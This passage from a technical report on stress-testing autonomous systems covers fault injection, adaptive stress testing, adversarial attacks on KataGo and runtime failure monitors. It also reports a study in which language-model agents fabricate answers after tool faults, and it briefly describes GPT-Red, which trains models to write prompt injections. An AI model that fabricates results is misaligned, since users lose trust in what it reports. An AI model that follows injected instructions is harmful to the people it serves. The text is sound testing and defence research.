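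Each version needs repeated runs because the agent's responses can vary randomly. If the agent approves the original request in 20 out of 20 runs and the reworded one in 12 out of 20, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With one run of each, the tester could easily have seen two approvals and missed the difference.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents that do scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks. The lighter tests swap in synonyms, change date formats and reorder the constraints. The stronger tests add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections halfway through the task. A correction needs its own relation, because the final result should match the corrected request, not the original. The benchmark also makes some of the agents' tools fail, so testers can combine changed requests with tool failures. The study's design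 is more useful than its failure rates, which come from two trials per configuration, five tasks per subject and models that are now old (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o).

### Random variation in training and in testing

Domain randomisation means choosing a simulator's settings at random, including lighting, surface friction, sensor noise and motor strength. Developers use it in training so that a system learns from many versions of the world and doesn't depend on one. Testers use it to expose a finished system to variations they would not have thought of. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends it for testing partly because the variations are cheap to produce and easy to reproduce. It also warns that someone who knows the field has to set realistic ranges, and that a biased generator will bias the results.

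If the same generator produces both the training data and the tests, the tests measure only how well the system handles the kind of variation it has practised on. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, which raised its total score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses.

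Cui and colleagues later tested a model from that training on their hardware faults. It beat the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT by 17 to 20 points when they turned or moved the main camera, which its training had covered, and by about 5 points when they changed the camera's field of view. On the other eight faults, including a miscalibrated arm, the two models scored within about 2 points of each other. The model had learned to cope with varied images by training on them, and a developer who tested it only on such images would have overestimated its robustness. Testers should therefore withhold some kinds of change, as well as some random draws, from the people who train the system.

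Because random draws change many settings at once, testers cannot tell from a failed run which ones mattered. They can save the settings, restore them to normal one by one, and draw a degradation curve for the setting that probably caused the failure. Programs can also use earlier results to choose which settings to try next.

### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately break or degrade a part, an input or a connection to see how the system responds. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a related technique, failure-path testing, in which testers trace the sequence of events from an initial error to a possible bad outcome. It advises them to check error messages and logs, see whether retries and fallbacks work, and repeat the tests after each code change.

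Testers can inject faults in steps too. The values below are illustrations.

| Fault | Steps | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Cover 10%, 20% and 40% of the camera's view, then all of it | Whether the car slows before it loses the lane |
| Delayed data | Hold back readings by 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds | Whether the software treats an old position as current |
| Failed tool | Return an error, then an incomplete answer, then last week's answer | Whether the agent reports a problem or carries on |
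| Cut communications | Drop the remote link for 1 second, 10 seconds and the rest of the trip | Whether the car can park without it |
| Unavailable helper | Answer after 10 seconds, 1 minute and 5 minutes, then never | How long the car waits and where |

The effect of a fault depends on when it happens and what form it takes. A car can lose its camera more safely in a parking space than halfway across a junction. A camera that goes black is easy to detect, but one that keeps sending its last good picture may appear to be working. Fei and colleagues tested robot arms with blacked-out cameras. With all cameras black, success fell nearly to zero, but with only the main camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of runs.

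Timing faults can do more damage than missing data. Chen and colleagues delayed the arm's commands by one, three and five steps. With a five-step delay (a quarter of a second at the benchmark's usual 20 commands per second), the seven models kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their normal success. Dropping up to a fifth of the commands harmed every model less, probably because an arm that misses a command can correct itself at the next one, while an arm with a constant delay always responds to where things were a moment earlier.

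Testers also have to record where a fault enters the system. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the model receives and found no loss. When they added similar noise to the motor controller's own estimate of that position, an error of 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks from 96% to 47%. Chen and colleagues say that they corrupted the model's input, as Cui's team did in the first test, yet their models kept on average only 39% of their normal success. Their noise included larger rotations, but Cui's team found no loss even in a test that corrupted the reported position completely. Neither result is a safe guide to how well these models tolerate a faulty position sensor until someone compares the two teams' code.

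Success rates alone are a poor measure of how a system copes with a fault. Testers should also measure how long the system takes to reach its fallback state, how much function it retains, how well it recovers once the part works again, and any new hazards the fallback creates.

When testers report how long a system takes to reach a safe state, they should include the runs in which it fails to do so before the test ends. Suppose they cut the taxi's remote link in 50 simulated trips. In 46 of them the car parks, after a median of 28 seconds and at most 70. In the other four it is still in the traffic lane when the simulation ends after five minutes. An average over the 46 would leave out the four trips that matter most. The testers should also record when the car raised an alarm or asked for help, which can help show whether a slow stop came from late detection or from a lack of places to park.

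Researchers can report retained function as an absolute success rate or as a share of the normal rate, and Chen and colleagues report both. Across all their changes, AVA-VLA succeeded in an average of 49.7% of runs and UniVLA in 39.7%. But UniVLA's normal success rate was also lower, so the two models kept almost the same share of their normal success, 52% and 50%. A buyer would care about the absolute rates, and an engineer looking for fragile designs would care about the shares.

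Testers check recovery by restoring the disabled part and watching what the system does next. A car that regains its camera after ten seconds should update its world model before it moves, because a pedestrian may have stepped into the road in the meantime.

### A fallback that failed across a city

Tests of one machine at a time can easily miss hazards that the fallback itself creates. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), videos showed several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stopping and asking for advice is a sensible response to a dark signal for one car at one junction, but many cars doing it at once added to the traffic jam.

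Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. It says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays contributed to congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

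A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose 40 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If an outage raises this to 120 a minute, the queue grows by 40 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes, probably in a traffic lane. A test with one car and one attentive helper would miss this delay because the helper would answer within 30 seconds.

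The waiting cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car without accounting for the others.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings shows that the cars could often deal with dark signals. It can't give a failure rate, because the company did not say how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. Waymo's account does show that the weak point was the confirmation checks. The company had set them up as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

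Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue for human checks, but some cars will cross without one, so a test of the change should measure dangerous crossings as well as waiting times. Testers could simulate hundreds of cars encountering failed traffic lights at the same time, and vary the number of available staff to find when the queue becomes unmanageable.

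They could then cut the mobile network as well. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that after a mishandled blackout regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might take out the lights, the network and some of the roads at once, and a car that relies on calling for help would then be unable to reach anyone.

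### Agents with faulty tools

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how language-model agents behave when their tools go wrong. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and injected nine types of fault at a chosen tool call. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it. They sorted the final answers from 2,100 runs into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported results that the agent stated as fact.

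The agents gave a correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and fabricated one in 6% to 26%. Reporting a failure honestly is like a car making a safe stop, while fabricating an answer is more like driving on with a frozen camera, because the recipient has no sign that anything went wrong.

How often runs ended in fabrication depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the tool refused access, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in honest failure. In one case an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The likely explanation, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, is that an error message gives an agent a reason to try again, while a shortened table does not. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data,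 the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

These rates may understate the danger, because the incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example when the tool had returned only a single row or an error message. The claim that the fault matters more than the model rests on a modest difference, since fault type accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%.

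A second program that compared the agents' answers with the tools' output reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. One of its checks recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved, which catches bad arithmetic but would presumably miss an error caused by retrieving only half the table.

A larger model may not help either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares two models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Injected faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score. The researchers chose a harsh mixture with many permanent faults, so the size of the drop does not predict the drop in everyday use. How well agents coped also varied with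 the software around the model, which controls, for example, what happens after an error.

To test a remedy, developers need to reproduce the fault exactly. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do this by recording every tool response in a normal run, then replaying the run with one response altered. Once the agent departs from its earlier path, its later calls go to the real tools. With the weakest of their five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten whatever remedy they tried, since a retry returns the same stale record. The refund agent would need a different remedy for stale data, such as a date on every order record and a rule against paying refunds based on an out-of-date record.

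## Searching automatically for situations that cause failure

When test situations are chosen at fixed steps or at random, most runs cover situations that the system handles well. A search program can instead use the result of each run to choose the next, moving closer to a failure. If a taxi drives into floodwater only under a rare combination of conditions, a search might find that combination through a series of runs in which the taxi stops closer and closer to the water.

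### Turning a requirement into a number

Falsification means searching a simulation for a sequence of events that makes the system break a stated requirement. A pass-or-fail result cannot guide the search, because it does not distinguish a run that nearly failed from one that went perfectly. Testers therefore convert the requirement into a number, called robustness, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it.

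Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. The robustness of a run is the car's smallest distance from any pedestrian, in metres, minus 2. If that distance is 3.5 metres, the run scores 1.5. If it is 1.2 metres, the run scores −0.8, and the search has found a failure.

When a requirement has several parts, its robustness is the smallest of their margins. Under the flood requirement from earlier, the car must stop at least 5 metres before the water and contact remote staff within 20 seconds. If it stops 7 metres away and makes contact after 17 seconds, its margins are 2 metres and 3 seconds. Metres and seconds are not comparable, so testers first divide each margin by a typical value. Using the limits as the typical values gives 2/5 = 0.4 and 3/20 = 0.15, so the search would look for situations that delay contact. Without the scaling, it would have concentrated on the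 stopping distance.

An optimisation program then searches for settings that lower the robustness score. In simulated annealing, for example, the program slightly alters a run's settings and keeps changes that reduce robustness. It sometimes also accepts a change that raises robustness, which helps it avoid getting stuck at settings only slightly worse than their neighbours.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) contrasts falsification with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model of the system never breaks a requirement. Such proofs are difficult for large, complex systems. Falsification can handle much larger systems, but when it finds no failures, the tester doesn't know whether any exist.

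Falsification also doesn't take into account how likely events are. An oncoming car can always swerve into the taxi's lane at the last moment, so a search for the lowest robustness may return many such crashes. Engineers usually care more about failures that are likely to happen.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. It treats the test as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *P(s′|s,a)* of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward *R(s,a)*, and a discount factor *γ* that sets how much later rewards count.

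The decision-maker in this process is an adversary that controls the surroundings of the system under test. The state *s* describes the whole simulator, including the car. The adversary's action is a disturbance *x*, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. The car's software responds as it normally would, and the simulator calculates the next state. The tester supplies *p(x|s)*, a model of how likely each disturbance is in state *s*. Later rewards count in full, so *γ* = 1.

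Lee and colleagues define the adversary's reward as follows:

- At each step before the end, it receives log *p(x|s)*, which is lower for less probable disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward *R_E* of zero or more.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from a failure.

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the run with the highest total among those that end in failure is also the most probable of them.

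Suppose the disturbance at each step is an error in the measured distance to a pedestrian. The errors are independent and normally distributed, so an error of *x* standard deviations has a log probability density of −*x*²/2 plus a constant. Two runs of four steps both end in a collision. In one, all four errors are 1.5 standard deviations, for a total of 4 × (−1.5²/2) = −4.5, ignoring the constants, which are the same for both runs. In the other, one error is 4 standard deviations and the rest are zero, which gives −4²/2 = −8. The run with four moderate errors is therefore e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely, but a tester who injected only single large faults would never find it.

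The penalty for missing has to be large. If *R_E* is 0 and *d* is in metres, an undisturbed run in which the car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres scores −3, which is higher than the collision's −4.5, so the search would select the near miss. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) prevents this with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance.

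Many simulators do not reveal their internal state. To use the method with these simulators, Lee and colleagues let the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the program can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. Engineers can replay a failure in the same way.

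The program chooses the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices tried so far. At each branching point, the program either tries a new seed or picks the previously tried seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average score after that seed, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the branching point, and *c* is a constant. The square-root term is larger for seeds that the program has rarely tried, so a few low scores early on do not rule out a promising branch.

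### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A US standards body accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. The researchers counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Their simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the search controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

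The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The program was steering the aircraft towards near-collisions, so these figures are not failure rates. In nearly 6 million encounters from the same two-aircraft traffic model, a later prototype had an estimated near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

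The most useful result was a flaw in how the systems on three aircraft coordinated. The systems exchanged messages in pairs to decide which aircraft would climb and which would descend. In rare cases, every aircraft received conflicting messages, and all three were then told to climb at the same rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The search found this flaw without any hint of where to look. It was a real defect that the developers already knew about and were working on.

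Another version of the method compares two systems by running them in parallel with the same seeds and rewarding the adversary when one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 runs, and TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39. Several of these runs share a starting situation, so it is fairer to compare the number of starting situations, which is 10 against 22. This still favours ACAS X, in line with other studies. The runs also showed that ACAS X, which warns later to avoid unnecessary warnings, can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

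### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a simple driving program as its car approached a crossing at 25 mph. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the car's sensor errors. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose. The table shows how many simulator steps they report for each method.

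| Starting situation | Tree search | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the kerb | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

In all three situations, the collisions the network found were more likely than those tree search found. The paper's claim that the network needed less than 1% of tree search's steps is wrong for the pedestrian further back, where it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million steps with the pedestrian near the kerb, 18,500 with the pedestrian further back and 16 million with two pedestrians. The network's advantage over a single run is smaller than the table's figures imply, and with the pedestrian further back,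 the easiest case, a single run took far fewer steps than the network.

Only the situation with the pedestrian further back led to a useful diagnosis. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it had very little time to respond. The researchers suggest making it look beyond the kerb. In the other two situations, they blamed the pedestrian, who had walked into the car.

### Unavoidable crashes, repeated failures and slow simulators

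Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reduced the number of unavoidable crashes by counting only those in which the car had behaved improperly. They used a published set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which gives a minimum safe distance and the response required once a car is closer than that. For a car approaching something stationary, the distance is

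*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b*

where *v* is the car's speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time and *b* the braking it must then apply. Corso and colleagues set *ρ* to 0 and *b* to 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the safe distance is then 9.1 metres. With a response time of half a second and their value for *a*, it would be 15.7 metres. The choice of *ρ* can thus decide whether the search counts a crash as the car's fault.

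Without the rules, most of the sampled collisions were not the car's fault. With them, the car had behaved improperly more than a quarter of the time in most collisions. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Some of this improvement follows by definition, since the new reward excludes blameless crashes. The rules also cover only what a car does once a situation is already dangerous, so a car that drove too fast towards a crossing hidden by parked vans might count as blameless. Testers should check some of the excluded crashes for errors of that kind.

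The same paper also addresses searches that keep finding similar failures. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary search kept returning runs in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. Corso and colleagues added a reward that increased with the average distance between matching points on the paths in a new failure and those in earlier ones. This encourages variety in where people and cars move, though two crashes with different paths may still have the same cause. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which instead uses quality-diversity search. Such searches typically divide situations into categories and keep the worst failure in each, so that one severe failure cannot displace those in other categories.

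The remaining problem is cost, because a detailed simulator may be too slow for thousands of runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search a crude simulator first and then adapt each failure to the detailed one:

1. Start the detailed simulator a few steps before the crash and search for disturbances that still cause one.
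2. Once a crash occurs, move the starting point earlier and search again.
3. Continue back to the beginning of the run, but discard the failure if five consecutive starting points produce no crash.

When the crude simulator lacked the filter that smooths the car's measurements, this took 2,750 detailed steps instead of 44,800, or 6% as many. When the crude simulator used longer time steps, the figure was 34%, or 44% if the network had to learn from scratch. The crude search without the filter took 112,000 steps to save 42,050 detailed ones, so it reduces total computation only if a crude step takes less than about 38% as much computation as a detailed step.

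### Finding the boundary and estimating the failure rate

Testers can use boundary search to find where acceptable performance ends, concentrating test runs near that limit. When only one condition varies, the search can repeatedly halve the interval between a value at which the system passes and one at which it fails. If a taxi passes at 10 mm of rain per hour and fails at 20, seven halvings locate the boundary to within 0.1 mm per hour, provided that repeated tests at the same rainfall give the same result.

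When several conditions vary together, the boundary is a surface, and testers use adaptive sampling. A program fits an approximate model to the results so far, predicts the outcomes of untested combinations, and runs those where the prediction is least certain or changes most sharply. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory uses this approach for autonomous vehicles. Adaptive sampling can show, for instance, that a taxi copes with heavy rain at 20 mph but only with light rain at 40 mph, which a degradation curve for rain alone would not show.

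Importance sampling estimates how often a system will fail by making dangerous disturbances more common in testing, then correcting for the change. If *p(x)* is the real probability of a disturbance and *q(x)* is its probability in the test, each failure gets a weight of *p(x)/q(x)*. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a car fails whenever a normally distributed sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens about once in 31,600 runs. A tester can draw errors from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half the runs fail. The tester then weights a failure at exactly 4 by e^−8, or about 0.0003, and failures at larger errors by less. With 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million runs to be as precise.

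The estimate can also be wrong even when its calculated uncertainty is small. If the car fails just as often when the error is below −4, the true failure rate is twice as high, but a test centred on +4 will almost never draw such an error. Testers can reduce this risk by first using a search that rewards variety to find the different kinds of failure, then making sure that *q* covers all of them.

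| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Can the system break this requirement? |
| Adaptive stress testing | What is the likeliest way for it to fail? |
| Boundary search | Where does acceptable performance end? |
| Importance sampling | How often will it fail? |

Whether a given failure rate is low enough for approval is a separate judgement.

### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

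A search for failures can succeed even against a system with an outstanding record. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but not see the network's weights. Its moves are in effect disturbances, but its reward needs no term for likelihood, because an opponent can play any move that works, however unusual.

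KataGo searches possible future positions before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits to those positions. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

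The adversary lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

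KataGo had played vast numbers of games against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. Its results are good evidence that a system can score well on average and still have a serious weakness. They don't show how often such weaknesses matter in ordinary use, where opponents who aren't looking for them will rarely produce the positions that expose them.

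KataGo's developers tried to repair it in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This seemed to work at first, since the original adversary lost all 50 games against a repaired version that used only 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

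Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had more of this practice, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91% at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training. Another ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

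Tseng and colleagues tried two repairs of their own. One made KataGo harder to beat, but not reliably so. In each of nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The final version could defeat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate adversary outside those rounds, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing and won 81% of games at 512 visits. However, *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, gives its win rate at 4,096 visits as only 4%.

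Their other repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat this version too, so the original type of network cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the system learns only from games against itself, but they have not shown this.

Human players find the various ring attacks much alike and equally easy to stop, but KataGo evidently learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common. Testers should therefore search a repaired system for new failures, because replaying the old ones shows only that the developers have fixed those.

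### Checking that a simulated failure is real

A search program can find failures caused by a mistake in the simulator as easily as ones caused by a mistake in the car. Engineers need to find out which kind of mistake caused a failure before they change the car.

Testers can begin by replaying a simulated failure with small changes to the simulator, such as shorter time steps. If the crash disappears, it may be an artefact. A more detailed simulator provides a stronger check, but an exact replay there can miss a genuine failure. A slight difference in braking, for example, may keep the car and the pedestrian from arriving at the same moment. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer therefore search for a similar crash instead of repeating the original disturbances. They only compared simulators, so their evidence cannot establish that the detailed one matches a real road.

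Engineers should also check what the simulator leaves out. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Real pilots would usually have received an earlier alert about nearby traffic, but the simulator left out the alert's effect. Such near-collisions are possible, but even rarer than the simulation implies.

Testers could next check the result on hardware. For a crossing, they could drive the real car on a closed track towards a soft dummy on a motorised platform that follows the simulated pedestrian's path. They can feed the recorded sensor errors into the car's software at the same moments as in the simulation. If the car stops safely, they can compare its logs with the simulation to find where the two differ, for example in the measured position of the dummy or in how quickly the brakes respond.

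Reproducing a failure once shows that it can happen, but not that the simulator predicts its frequency correctly. To check that, testers write down a predicted failure rate and then count failures in real runs. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will fail in 30% of runs in a certain situation, and on the track it fails in 4 out of 40. If the prediction were right, the chance of four or fewer failures would be about 0.3%, so the simulator probably overestimates the failure rate in that situation.

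The track tests must include situations in which the simulator predicts success. Otherwise they can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator misses. For instance, a simulator that represents floodwater as a wet road surface can't simulate a car floating away, so no search inside it will find that failure.

### Scenarios and surroundings from generative models

Generative models can supply test situations that nobody programmed by hand. Given an incident report and a description of the domain, a language model can write many variations of the incident for a simulator to run. Testers need to check these for physical impossibilities and repetition. The variations also come without probabilities, so testers cannot rank them by likelihood, as in adaptive stress testing, without a separate model of how often such events occur.

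Generated text can serve as a test for language-model agents. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a model to write prompt injections, texts meant to make another model follow an attacker's instructions. The models under attack train at the same time, so the attacker has to keep finding stronger attacks. The paper reports that the defending models' robustness rose fairly steadily on tests not used in training. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the model it had practised on and did worse against others.

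This result is more encouraging than KataGo's, but resisting a fixed set of unseen tests is easier than resisting an attacker trained against the finished model. A shop with a refund agent would want both kinds of test. It would also want to compare the generated attacks with suspicious messages in its own mailbox, because an agent that resists generated attacks may still fail against real ones.

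For robots, a video-generating model can replace a conventional simulator. It receives the current camera image and the robot's next movement, and generates the image the camera would probably record next. The robot's software responds to that image, and the cycle repeats. This avoids modeling every object by hand, but small errors can accumulate because each image depends on the ones before it. For example, a cup might change shape, or move before the gripper touches it.

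Developers who compare such a simulator with reality often report the correlation between simulated and real results, but a high correlation can hide large errors. Suppose four versions of a robot's software succeed in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of real runs, and in 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of simulated runs. The correlation is perfect, so the simulator would correctly pick the best version. But it overestimates success by 30 percentage points on average, and by 45 points for the worst version. Testers who want to predict failures need both the correlation and the size of these errors, measured separately for the unusual situations in which they plan to use the simulator.

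## Testing whether the system recognises the limits of its competence

A search program can find a taxi's failures in a simulator, but on the road the taxi needs a way to detect that it is about to fail. Engineers often use a runtime monitor, a separate check on the system during operation that can raise an alarm or trigger the fallback state. Many monitors detect inputs unlike the training data. They assume that a learned system does well on inputs like its training data and badly on all others, which is only roughly true.

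### Why unfamiliar inputs and failures differ

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the system can handle it or fail, which gives four cases. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give figures for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It was right about 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of the same images after the researchers brightened them. With 1,000 images of each kind, that gives:

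| | Handled | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ordinary brightness) | 937 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened) | 804 | 196 |

A monitor that rejects every brightened image and accepts every ordinary one would catch 196 of the 259 errors, but it would miss the 63 errors on ordinary images and reject 804 correct answers. Better novelty detection would not help, because this monitor already separates brightened images from ordinary ones perfectly.

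Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. In 18 of them, the unfamiliar images showed things the network had no class for, so it was bound to get them wrong. Even in those 18, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

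They conclude that testers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the same detectors for a different reason. Many measure a network's uncertainty, or an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal features, and neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. A network trained on thousands of cat photographs may still be uncertain about a blurred one. These detectors can therefore be poor guides to novelty as well as to errors.

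It can still make sense to reject some inputs that the system would have handled correctly. If a car's pedestrian detector were right about only 80% of images in an unfamiliar kind of light, few engineers would want the car to rely on it, even though most of the alarms raised by rejecting those images would be unnecessary.

### How the main detectors work

The most direct way to look for novelty is to measure distance from the training data:

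1. Run the training examples through the network and save each one's feature vector, the list of numbers that an inner layer computes from it.
2. Compute the vector for a new input and measure its distance from, say, the tenth-nearest saved vector.
3. Do the same for ordinary inputs held back from training, and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of them fall below it.

A variant, the Mahalanobis distance, is √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)), where *x* is the new vector, *μ* the average training vector and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. It gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot. Either distance can be large for a harmless reason, such as an unusual wall colour.

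Another method is to train several networks, perhaps five, on the same task from different random starting points and raise an alarm when their outputs diverge. Training leads the networks to give similar answers on familiar inputs, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones. They can still all make the same mistake if it comes from their shared training data. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one, so some robot monitors instead sample several actions from a single policy and measure how much they differ.

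A monitor can also use the network's own confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers given with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. Networks are often overconfident, and developers can correct this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top answer's probability is 94% without the correction and 74% with *T* = 2. Developers choose *T* on held-out data, so the correction may be wrong when conditions change.

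Finally, developers can train a failure predictor, a small network that reads a robot policy's internal signals and estimates whether the current run will fail. In *SAFE* (2025), the predictor learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks. Developers only have to label each run as a success or failure, without marking when it went wrong. One version of the predictor converts the signals at each time step into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total.

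*SAFE* compares all these signals on robot arms doing simulated tasks the predictor had not trained on. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the probability (%) that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50.

| Signal | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest-uncertainty step) | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – |
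| Distance between feature vectors | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| Trained failure predictor | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

The trained predictor has the best average, but it beats the other signals in only two of the four columns. Confidence does worst. Dividing all the scores by the same constant would probably not fix this, because the measure depends on how the confidence values rank the runs, and calibration mainly changes what those values mean.

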